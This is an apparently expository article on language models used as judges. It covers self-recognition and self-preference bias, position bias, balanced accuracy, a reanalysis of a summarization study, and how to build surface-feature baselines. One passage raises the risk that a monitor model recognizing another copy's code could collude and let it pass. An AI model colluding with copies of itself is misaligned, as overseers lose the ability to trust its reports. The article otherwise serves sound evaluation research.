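# Surface-feature baselines and self-preference bias in language model judging

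## Language models as judges and how claims about "self" are measured

A judge is a language model used to evaluate text or code. It may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or reply yes or no to a question about an answer. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Several studies report that judges recognize their own output and rate it too highly, which researchers call self-preference bias. Much of that evidence comes from tests on which a crude rule, such as "choose the longer answer", scores about as well as the model does. Whether a good score on such a test shows anything about "self" depends on how the test works.

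### What a judge does

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the use of large language models (LLMs) as judges its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Older automatic metrics are of little use for such questions because they compare an output with a reference text. GPT-4 agreed with human raters in over 80% of cases, about as often as the human raters agreed with one another.

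In one of their examples, a user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A returns three fragments that keep repeating the phrase about increasing the money supply. Assistant B writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 prefers B as more helpful, relevant and detailed, and few people would disagree. But B's answer is also several times longer than A's, and one of its three examples says that bond purchases push interest rates up, when they normally push them down. GPT-4 still called the answer accurate. We can't tell from this one verdict whether GPT-4 weighed the economics or the amount of text.

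Language model judges are most familiar from benchmarks. MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions published by Zheng and colleagues, uses a judge to compare or grade chatbots' answers. Judges also supply the reward signal in training, the number that training pushes a model to raise. In *SIGMA* (2026), a method for training a model on a written specification of its behavior, the model grades its own answers. It makes a separate call for each criterion in a rubric, each call returns a pass or a fail, and the reward is the mean. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, samples a group of K candidate pieces of reasoning and has a copy of the same model compare them two at a time. A candidate earns a reward for how often it wins its K − 1 comparisons, on top of a reward for the final outcome. Because every candidate comes from the same model, a judge's preference for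 its own work cannot change the ranking, but a preference for long answers could, and training would then reward length.

Language model judges also review work. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) mentions academic peer review. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) mentions code review and monitoring, in which one model checks the output of another that its developers do not fully trust. Monitoring carries a risk beyond favoritism, because a monitor that recognized a program as the work of another copy of itself might collude with that copy and let the program through. Developers test for self-preference. For example, Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section called "Claude self-preference evaluation".

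### Self-recognition and self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-recognition and self-preference by a model's behavior, without assuming that the model has any notion of itself. Self-recognition is the ability to distinguish one's own outputs from texts by other models or by people. Self-preference means favoring one's own outputs over such texts. In this reading, which they call "prosaic", "self" means only that the same underlying model wrote the text and is now judging it, perhaps under a quite different prompt.

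On this reading, a model can show self-preference without self-recognition, or the reverse. Suppose a model writes heavily documented code and, as a judge, favors documented code. It will prefer its own program to a competing one with few comments, but it would prefer another author's documented program just as readily, so its self-preference doesn't depend on recognizing its own work. Now suppose a model opens all its summaries with the same stock phrase. It may use that phrase to identify its own summary but ignore it when judging quality, checking each summary against the article instead. This model recognizes its own work without favoring it. A study that demonstrates one property therefore hasn't demonstrated the other, and showing that recognition causes self-preference requires a further argument, which Panickssery and colleagues tried to supply with experiments on summarization.

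Self-preference is a bias only when the quality of the output does not justify the verdict. If a model's answers are better, any fair judge will favor them, including the model itself. Establishing bias therefore requires an independent estimate of quality. In an early study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, but they declined to conclude that the model was favoring itself because the data were limited and the differences small.

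### The pairwise and individual formats

Researchers put both questions, about authorship and about quality, in one of two formats. In the pairwise format the judge sees two texts and picks one. In the individual format it sees a single text and answers yes or no, or gives a score. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, used all four combinations, with these wordings:

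| | Pairwise format | Individual format |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | "Which response is your original output?" | "Is this response your original output?" |
| Self-preference | "Which one of the two responses would you rate as higher quality?" | "Does this response meet your own standards of quality?" |

Only a few words change within a column, so a judge could answer the authorship question as if it were the quality question and give the same answers as if it had recognized the author.

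Pairwise comparison and individual scoring differ in how many verdicts they require and how much text the judge sees. Comparing every model with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings, so twenty models need 190 verdicts for each question, whereas individual scoring needs twenty. Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and may drift when the judge model changes. Recognition is usually easier in the pairwise format. St. Amand and colleagues point out that the judge sees about twice as much text and can compare the two candidates directly. The difference it finds may just be length. Pairwise and individual scores for the same model measure performance on different tasks and should be reported in separate columns.

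Some studies record only the model's choice, while others also use the probabilities it assigns to the possible replies. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, divide the probability of one option by the sum of the probabilities of both to get a confidence between 0 and 1 for each pair. To measure quality in the individual format, they ask the model for a rating from one to five and average the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

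### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to pick the text shown first, or the text shown second, regardless of content. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The judges mostly favored the first text.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also change their verdicts when the texts are swapped, and the direction of the bias varies from model to model. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 items, picking the second text both times on 794 of them and the first text both times on one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such items and also favored the second text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with a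 much weaker lean. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This complicates research on self-preference, because favoring one's own text would count as a bias precisely when the two texts are equally good.

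The standard remedy is to show each pair twice, with the order swapped. A judge that always picks the second text is then right once and wrong once on every pair, and its score comes out at 50%, as it should. Researchers combine the two verdicts in different ways:

- Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and call everything else a tie.
- Panickssery and colleagues average the two confidences, so that a judge with 0.9 confidence in its own text when it stands second and 0.4 when it stands first gets 0.65 for the pair.
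- With a large sample, a study can also show each pair once in random order and let the errors cancel on average, which halves the cost.

In the individual format, the judge sees one text at a time, but the order of items in the prompt can still affect its judgment. St. Amand and colleagues present each text twice, swapping which of two reply tokens stands for acceptance. Order can also affect scoring against a list of criteria. When *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed order with rankings from a balanced one, the top-ranked answer changed in 21–38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study.

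### Balanced accuracy

In the individual format, a judge may answer "yes" to nearly every text or to almost none. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 very rarely identified a text as its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer "yes". When a judge's answers are this lopsided, its accuracy depends mostly on how many of the texts are its own.

Take 300 texts, of which 100 are the judge's own. A judge that always answers "no" is right about the other 200 and scores 66.7% without having told anything apart. Balanced accuracy removes the effect by scoring own texts and others' texts separately and giving each half the weight:

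BA = ½(P(yes | own) + P(no | other))

Here P(yes | own) is the share of its own texts that the judge claims, and P(no | other) is the share of other texts that it disclaims. A judge that answers "yes" at a fixed rate q regardless of author scores ½(q + (1 − q)), or 50%, whether it always answers "no" (q = 0), always answers "yes" (q = 1) or does something in between. Its raw accuracy on the same 300 texts would be ⅔ − q/3, which falls from 66.7% to 33.3% as q rises from 0 to 1, so differences in raw accuracy can reflect how readily a judge claims texts rather than how well it recognizes its own.

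The distortion can easily reverse a ranking of judges or create one where they perform equally well. Suppose one judge claims 90% of its own texts and 80% of the others, while a second claims 10% of its own and none of the others. Their raw accuracies on this set are 43.3% and 70%, but both have a balanced accuracy of 55% because the gap between their two yes-rates is the same ten points. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) make the general case for using the measure on judges. They relate it to Youden's J, an older statistic from diagnostic testing, which here equals P(yes | own) − P(yes | other), so BA = (J + 1)/2. A negative J, or a balanced accuracy clearly below 50%, means that the judge distinguishes the two groups but labels them the wrong way round. Since balanced accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge claims most texts or few, Barkhordar and Thapa recommend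 publishing both yes-rates beside it.

Pairwise tests do not need the correction, because every pair contains exactly one text of each kind, so plain accuracy has a chance level of 50%.

### Surface features and the 50% line

Chance, though, is only the score of a judge that ignores the texts. A surface feature is a property that a reader can see in a text without understanding it, such as its length, its formatting or the presence of comments. For code, Barkhordar and Thapa look at length in characters, comment lines, type hints (notes that declare what kind of value a function takes or returns) and docstrings (descriptions at the head of a function). They print two versions of one of GPT-5's solutions, a short function that checks whether all the items in a collection have the same length. The first is as GPT-5 wrote it, and the second has no docstring or comments and uses neutral variable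 names. The two versions behave identically, but a reader who knew no Python could tell them apart at a glance.

Models differ consistently in such features, and this is what makes 50% a weak standard. Suppose a judge's own text is the longer one in a share L of the pairs, and suppose the judge picks the longer text with probability p, whoever wrote it. Its accuracy at "recognizing itself" will be

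pL + (1 − p)(1 − L)

If a judge with no knowledge of authorship picks the longer answer 80% of the time (p), and its own answer is longer in 90% of pairs (L), it picks its own answer 74% of the time. Against a wordier opponent, with L at 10%, the same judge picks its own answer 26% of the time. A significance test doesn't distinguish this preference for length from a preference for its own writing. On 250 pairs, 74% is more than seven standard errors above 50%, which is strong evidence only against random choice.

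The two remedies above don't correct for length either. Swapping the order of the texts cancels the effect of position, but each text keeps its length. Balanced accuracy corrects for a general tendency to say "yes", but a judge that claims every text above a certain length as its own will still score well above 50% if its own texts tend to be longer. For example, if 90% of its own texts and 30% of the others exceed that length, it scores 80%.

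Length is the easiest confound to check, but there are others. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), high recognition scores went together with stock openings and refusals in the answers. A judge may pick the text that looks better and call it its own, or favor wording that it finds probable, which its own wording tends to be. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model may prefer its own wrong answer on questions it cannot answer correctly because it judges those questions badly, and that it might have preferred the same kind of answer from any source. All of these can lift a score well above 50%, so the score needs to be compared with what a judge with no knowledge of authorship would get on the same items.

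## The study that tied self-preference to self-recognition

Researchers had noticed before 2024 that language models tend to favor their own text. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that a model prefers its own text because it recognizes the text as its own. They trained models to recognize their own summaries and found that self-preference rose along with recognition. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the proposal as still in dispute and lists familiarity and answer quality among the rival explanations.

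### The summaries and the questions

The study used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections with human-written summaries. XSUM pairs BBC articles with single-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 (the small chat version, with 7 billion parameters) summarized the same articles, and each model judged its own summaries against those written by people and by the other two models.

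The researchers removed some giveaways from the model summaries by deleting openings such as "Here are some highlights from the article", stripping bullet points and trailing punctuation, and matching the capitalization to that of the human summaries. They capped the length of the summaries but did not equalize it. The XSUM prompt specified one sentence of at most 30 words, and the CNN/DailyMail prompt specified three or four lines of fewer than 20 words each. One human XSUM summary printed in the paper, about two buses destroyed by fire in Belfast, has 17 words, so a 30-word model summary would be nearly twice as long.

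In the pairwise format, the judge read the article and both summaries. Depending on the prompt, it then had to answer "1" or "2" to identify either the summary it had written or the one it preferred. Its score was its confidence in its own summary, averaged over both orders of the summaries and then over all pairs.

### Scores before fine-tuning

| Judge | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail | Verdicts that flipped with order |
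|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.912 | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 | 58% |
| Llama 2 | 0.514 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 89% |

The paper's headline figure is GPT-4's 73.5% accuracy at picking out its own summaries. The scores in the table are average confidences, which can differ from accuracy. If pairs on which the verdict flipped count as half right, GPT-4's accuracy is 69% on XSUM and 79% on CNN/DailyMail, or 74% overall, close to the reported 73.5%.

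Only GPT-4's scores are clearly above chance. On CNN/DailyMail, it identified its own summary in both orders on 59.5% of pairs and the wrong one in both orders on 2.2%. Llama 2 changed its answer when the order changed on nearly every CNN/DailyMail pair, so its score of 0.505 reflects only position. For GPT-3.5, the paper's claim that all three models recognize and favor their own summaries holds only on XSUM. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 leaned toward other authors' summaries on both the recognition and preference questions. The paper reports no error bars or significance tests.

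Pooling the scores against the three opponents hides differences between them. All three judges were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and human summaries were the only ones Llama 2 could tell from its own. A judge that can tell machine text from human text perfectly but can't tell one model from another would get every pair with a human summary right and half of the rest. Since a third of the pairs contain a human summary, it would score 67%. Most of the gap between 50% and GPT-4's headline figure could therefore come from an ability to spot human writing. The separate scores also show that, surprisingly, GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although Llama 2 is the weaker and presumably less similar model.

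The individual format gave weaker results. To make them comparable with the pairwise results, the researchers divided the judge's score for its own summary by the sum of its scores for both summaries, so chance is again 0.5. On XSUM, GPT-4's self-recognition score was 0.71 against human summaries and 0.64 against Llama 2's, but only 0.53 against GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 against human summaries and at most 0.51 against another model's. Llama 2 stayed within 0.005 of chance. Self-preference was weaker still. GPT-4's quality ratings gave 0.60 against human summaries and 0.51 against GPT-3.5's, which means it rated its own summaries about 4% higher than GPT-3.5's.

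These results may not carry over to other tasks. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test on pairs of short fables in which GPT-4 scored below 50% and GPT-3.5 did better. Two later studies found no consistent self-recognition across ten models, according to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026).

### Fine-tuning for recognition

A correlation across three models would prove little, so the researchers changed the models' ability to recognize themselves and measured how their preferences changed. They did this by fine-tuning, or continuing a model's training on examples of one task. They used 500 articles from each dataset for training and the other 500 for testing. Each training example showed the model its own summary next to someone else's, with the correct answer about which one it had written. Training did not include the preference question. The researchers fine-tuned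 GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but not GPT-4, and they also tried shorter runs with two or ten examples.

The table shows a selection of the results for GPT-3.5, including three of the control tasks.

| GPT-3.5 trained on | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Authorship, XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
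| Authorship, CNN/DailyMail | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Length, XSUM | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.474 | 0.427 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Readability, CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

After training on authorship, GPT-3.5 picked out and preferred its own summaries far more often. Training on one dataset raised both recognition and preference on the other. When the researchers plotted recognition against preference for all their models, the points lay roughly along a straight line. Later papers cite the study for this linear relation.

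The evidence from Llama 2 is much less orderly. The paper reports that both models passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 articles, yet Llama 2's recognition scores after that training range from 0.454 to 0.793. Another Llama 2 score can't be right. A version trained always to answer "1" has a recognition score of 0.949 on CNN/DailyMail, although 97.6% of its verdicts flipped when the summaries were swapped. When a verdict flips, the judge's confidence in its own summary is below 0.5 in one of the two orders, so the pair can contribute at most 0.75. The case for a linear relation therefore rests mainly on GPT-3.5.

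The researchers also considered whether the causation might run the other way, with fine-tuning improving the models' summaries and the models then identifying their own work by its quality. They had judges compare summaries from the fine-tuned models with summaries from the original models. Some fine-tuned models had deteriorated so badly that they wrote summaries containing only the characters "1" and "2". For the rest, judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries, with an average preference of 0.46 for the fine-tuned models' summaries. Better writing is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of training. The comparison doesn't show how GPT-4 answers the authorship question without fine-tuning, however. It may use a quality heuristic, picking the better summary and calling it its own.

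### Recognition and preference on the same pair

If recognition causes preference, a judge should prefer the summaries it recognizes as its own. The study measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Before fine-tuning, τ between GPT-3.5's confidence in having written a summary and its confidence in preferring it was 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail. After fine-tuning, τ ranged from 0.39 to 0.82 across all training runs.

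Later studies found the same pattern. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference across more than 6,600 cases of harmful self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used a ratio to measure how much judges unduly favored their own outputs. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

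However, a correlation of this kind doesn't require recognition. The highest correlation before fine-tuning was 0.73, for Llama 2 on XSUM, where its ability to tell its own summaries from others was close to chance. Anything that makes a model favor a summary under both prompts, such as length or fluency, would produce such a correlation.

### What the control tasks rule out

Fine-tuning of any kind might raise both self-recognition and self-preference scores. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on five tasks unrelated to authorship: choosing the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one by a standard formula, always answering "1", and answering at random. They report that these models fell on the same line as the others, and they take this as evidence against a confounder.

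The controls do resolve the original worry for GPT-3.5. None of its control versions scored above 0.63 on either question, so extra training alone doesn't produce strong recognition or preference. Two of the five controls add very little, though, because the version trained to answer "1" and the version trained to answer randomly both chose by position on essentially every pair. That automatically puts their recognition and preference scores at 0.5, the center of the plot, where a point fits a line of any slope through the center.

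The length control can support a different conclusion. After GPT-3.5 was trained to compare lengths on CNN/DailyMail, it scored 0.169 for recognizing its own summaries and 0.188 for preferring them, though its training had included neither question. Most likely, it kept choosing the longer summary regardless of the prompt, and its own summaries were usually shorter. The length, authorship and preference prompts have similar layouts and all require a "1" or a "2", so a habit learned on one could easily carry over to the others. But if training on length makes a model answer the preference question by length, training on authorship may make it answer that question by authorship. The recognition and preference scores would then rise together in trained models even if untrained models never prefer a text because they recognize it.

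The carry-over is not complete. After length training on XSUM, GPT-3.5 flipped 60% of its authorship verdicts when the order changed but only 16% of its preference verdicts. It clearly treated the two questions differently even though its average scores, 0.572 and 0.567, are nearly equal, so a point on the line can represent quite different behavior on individual pairs.

Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence, not proof, of causation. They limit the claim to the level of capability, meaning that a model that is better at recognizing its own text shows stronger self-preference. They write that their controls cannot establish that a judge prefers a given summary because it recognizes that summary. To test this, they suggest paraphrasing texts until the judge no longer recognizes them and then measuring preference again.

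### Swapped author labels

In another experiment, which needed no training, the researchers asked the preference question again but printed the source after each summary, as in "(GPT-4's summary)". The labels were correct in one condition and swapped in the other. If judges favor whichever summary they identify as their own, they should prefer the one labeled as theirs in both conditions.

On XSUM, swapping the authorship labels lowered self-preference for two of the three judges. GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels barely mattered. GPT-4's preference went from 0.94 to 0.89, so it kept choosing the summary it had written even when that summary was labeled as someone else's. GPT-4's strongest preference in the study therefore came from something in the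 text, which outweighed the label.

Llama 2's results are hard to interpret. Its preference for its own CNN/DailyMail summaries was 0.505 without labels and 0.97 with them, whether the labels were right or wrong. If it had been following the names in the labels, correct and incorrect labels would have moved its preference in opposite directions.

Even on XSUM, the experiment shows that naming a summary's author can change a judge's verdict, not that the judge identifies the author of an unlabeled text. GPT-4 could also favor "GPT-4's summary" because its training data describe GPT-4 as a strong model. If so, other judges should favor the same label. To test this, each judge would need to see labeled pairs in which neither summary is its own.

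### Quality

The first version of the paper had no human ratings, so Panickssery and colleagues used an indirect argument to show that the models' self-preference went beyond any difference in quality. For each pair of models, they added each model's score for preferring its own summaries over the other's. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with a score of 0.8, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with a score of 0.4. The sum is 1.2, whereas two judges who agreed on quality would reach exactly 1. The observed sums exceeded 1, so both models must have favored their own summaries on some articles. This result does not show why, since two judges who each liked the style they write in would produce the same sums.

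The NeurIPS version adds 900 human judgments from 20 annotators. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time. The paper concludes that the models, GPT-4 in particular, favor their own summaries by more than the difference in quality warrants. GPT-4's averages of 0.705 and 0.912 overstate this excess because they include pairs with human-written summaries. Self-preference was strongest on those pairs, and the annotators did not rate them.

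Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the summarization experiment with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. They took the pairs in which GPT-5 ranked the judge's own summary below its rival, and compared how often the judge voted for that summary with how often it voted for other models' losing summaries. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own losing summary than for another model's, by 18 percentage points on CNN/DailyMail and 23 on XSUM. For GPT-3.5, the gaps were 22 and 20 points in the same direction. The samples are small, from 59 to 173 examples each, and depend on GPT-5's judgment, but they show no sign of favoritism in the setting where the claim originated.

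### The missing length rule

The study's length control and a surface-feature baseline measure different things. A length baseline doesn't use the judge. It picks the summary with more words in each pair and records how often that summary is the judge's own, which shows how much of a recognition score length alone could produce. For the length control, the study retrained a model to compare lengths and then asked it about authorship and preference. This shows whether recognition and preference scores still move together after a different kind of training.

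Neither the first version of the paper nor the NeurIPS version, including its appendices, reports the score of a "choose the longer summary" rule. The length control gives only indirect evidence of that score, and only for GPT-3.5. If the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 kept choosing the longer summary on CNN/DailyMail, its score of 0.169 (compared with 0.481 before fine-tuning) implies that a "choose the shorter summary" rule would find GPT-3.5's own text in roughly 83% of pairs. The researchers never fine-tuned GPT-4, so its 73.5% has no length control.

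Later work gives good reason to want a surface-feature baseline for this study. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2024) tested a newer model on the same two datasets, among others. They found that Llama 3 used length as a cue, and that its ability to tell its own text from other models' mostly disappeared once they trimmed all texts to the same length. Whether such a cue is a confounder or a legitimate way for a model to recognize its own work, its contribution can be measured. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, who ran the original study, supplied their generated summaries with the NeurIPS version, so a surface-feature baseline can still be scored on the original pairs.

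## Building a surface-feature baseline and reading the comparison

A surface-feature baseline is the score that a fixed rule, or a small classifier restricted to surface features, gets on the same items as the judge. It shows what the judge would score if it used only a surface feature such as text length or formatting. Computing it takes a few lines of code and no further model calls.

### Partial-input baselines

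Researchers used baselines of this kind before language models became judges. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis, each a sentence, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task requires reading both sentences, so the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common answer. On SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, that guess is right 34.3% of the time, but the classifier was right 67.0% of the time.

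The cause was the shortcuts many crowd workers took when they had to write one hypothesis of each kind for a premise. To contradict the premise, they added a word such as "not" or "nobody". For the open case, they made up a motive or purpose, which tends to lengthen a sentence. Half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (roughly, words) belong to that class. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets. On six of them, their classifier clearly beat the score for always choosing the most common answer. On one of those six, it also beat the best published system without seeing any premises.

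Poliak and colleagues also cite the Story Cloze task, which looks much like a pairwise judging test. A system reads a four-sentence story and picks the right ending from two candidates. An earlier group had got the best results of the time by ignoring the story and classifying the endings by their writing style.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed when language models write the hypotheses, and that a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses does much better on another model's than on the human-written ones in SNLI. If models share writing habits, a cue that separates a judge's text from human text may be useless for separating it from another model's text.

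### Writing and scoring the rules

For a pairwise test, the procedure has six steps.

1. List the surface features in which the texts might differ. For code, Barkhordar and Thapa used length, docstrings, type hints and comment lines. For prose, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, a paper on detecting machine-written text, drew up a longer list that includes em dashes, curly quotes, Markdown formatting, connectives such as "Moreover", inflated words such as "utilizing", and length. The prompt itself belongs on the list as well. In an early version of one of Barkhordar and Thapa's tasks, which asked judges to match code to named models, the names appeared in the same order as the solutions. Eight of the ten runs scored 86–99%.

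2. Write one rule for each feature, and try it in both directions: "choose the longer text" and "choose the shorter text". Each rule looks only at the two texts and returns a choice or a tie.

3. Score every rule on exactly the items that count toward the judge's score. Judges refuse some questions, and researchers drop pairs in which one text is empty or the two are identical. Suppose the judge's own text is longer in 160 of 200 pairs, and the judge declines to answer on 20 of the other 40. The length rule scores 80% on the full set but 89% on the 180 pairs that the judge answered. Only the 89% is comparable with the judge's accuracy.

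4. Count a tie as half a correct answer, which is what a coin flip would earn on average. Length rarely ties, but "choose the solution with a docstring" often does. If that rule is right on 45 pairs, wrong on 5 and undecided on 150, it scores (45 + 75)/200, or 60%. The judge's choices on the 50 pairs where only one solution has a docstring deserve a separate look, because the 60% hides a cue that works nine times out of ten when it is there.

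5. Correct for multiple tests. A study with several judges, opponents and rules runs dozens of significance tests, and about one in twenty will pass at the 5% level even if there is nothing to find. Barkhordar and Thapa apply the Holm correction within each table of results. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. Given p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, it keeps 0.004 and 0.015 and rejects 0.03, which exceeds the third threshold of 0.025.

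6. Report the best rule as an upper bound on what any one rule from the list would have achieved if someone had fixed it in advance. Picking the winner after seeing the scores flatters it. On 200 pairs, four unrelated features that carry no information about authorship, each tried in both directions, will still produce a best rule of about 55% on average.

A judge that beats the upper bound has beaten every rule on the list, so the bound is a strict test of the claim that a judge does better than surface features. It is too lenient, however, for testing the opposite claim, that a rule does as well as the judge. Anyone arguing that length explains a judge's score should name the length rule before looking at the results, or choose the rule on half of the pairs and score it on the other half.

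The bound also covers only the rules that somebody thought of. In one of Barkhordar and Thapa's runs, GPT-5 had to identify code written by a model called Codestral. It scored 57.3%, compared with 51.0% for the best rule. Codestral had left a stray formatting marker in 79 of its 257 answers. GPT-5 was right on 72% of the items with the marker and on exactly half of the others.

In the individual format, there is no second text to compare lengths with, so the rule needs a cutoff, such as "claim every text of more than 900 characters". Researchers should set the cutoff on separate texts, because tuning it on the texts they score will inflate the baseline. They should score the rule by balanced accuracy, as they do the judge.

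### Adding a trained classifier

Two models may differ slightly in many features. A single rule uses only one feature, but a trained classifier can combine them. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight learned from labeled examples, adds the results and converts the sum into the probability that a given model wrote the text. Given a pair of texts, the classifier picks the one with the higher probability, so it does the same task as the judge.

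Barkhordar and Thapa's classifier uses the frequencies of short strings of two to five characters. They test it with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the programming problems into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until every group has been tested. All solutions to a problem stay in the same group, so the classifier is never tested on a problem it was trained on. Across twelve pairs of models, it picked the right solution 74% to 100% of the time. The hardest pair was Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiMo-V2-Pro, on which the best single rule reached only 57%. The listed rules therefore miss most of what separates those two models' code. Short strings also capture variable names and the functions a model tends to use, so this classifier measures more of a model's style than length and formatting.

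For prose, the recent evidence is about telling machine text from human text, which was also the easiest distinction for the judges in the summarization study. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained a logistic regression on counts of the patterns in their list. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so 50% is again chance. The patterns alone reached 76–82% on the MIRAGE benchmark and 88–91% on the DetectRL benchmark. A detector that uses a language model's internal activations added 13–24 points on MIRAGE and 9–12 on DetectRL. The extra points may still come from style, since activations also encode surface features that the list left out.

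Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used 14 measures of style, including sentence length, punctuation and readability. Logistic regression on these measures separated human from machine text with over 90% accuracy in each of five domains and for seven of eight models, with GPT-OSS 120B the exception at 79.45%. Only lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and entropy (how evenly a text spreads its use of different words) mattered consistently across domains and models. The importance of the other measures, including document length, varied by domain and model. A baseline that uses length alone can therefore badly understate how well surface features separate the texts on some tasks, and a feature list that worked on one dataset may need revising for the next.

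The classifier's score is a lower bound on how much authorship signal the texts hold. It shows little about how an untrained judge works, because the classifier was trained on hundreds of labeled examples and the judge on none. If the classifier scores 95% and the judge 52%, the texts contain a clear signal that the judge isn't using. If the scores are reversed, the prompt probably reveals the answer, though the judge may instead be using a feature that the classifier cannot represent.

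### Conflict items

Suppose models A and B each take a self-recognition test of 200 pairs. In both tests, the model's own text is longer in 160 pairs, so the rule "choose the longer text" scores 80%. Both models score 75%.

| | Right when own text is longer (160 pairs) | Right when own text is shorter (40 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 160 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 160 (80%) |
| Model A | 140 (87.5%) | 10 (25%) | 150 (75%) |
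| Model B | 120 (75%) | 30 (75%) | 150 (75%) |

In 40 pairs, the model's own text is shorter, so the surface rule gives the wrong answer. On these conflict items, a model that follows the rule will choose differently from one that recognizes its own text. Model A's accuracy falls to 25% on them, while Model B's stays at 75%.

The same difference appears in how often each model agrees with the rule. Model A picks the longer text in 170 pairs (the 140 it gets right when its own text is longer and the 30 it gets wrong when its own is shorter), which is 85%. Model B picks it in 130, or 65%. Some agreement is inevitable, because two procedures that are usually right will often be right together. A judge with 75% accuracy whose errors had nothing to do with length would agree with the rule on

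0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%

of the pairs. This is exactly B's figure, and A's is 20 points higher. Averaging a model's accuracy on the 160 pairs with its accuracy on the 40, on the same principle as balanced accuracy, gives 56% for A and 75% for B. Model A still picks the longer text a little more often when the text is its own (87.5%) than when it isn't (75%), but with only 40 conflict items that gap could easily be noise.

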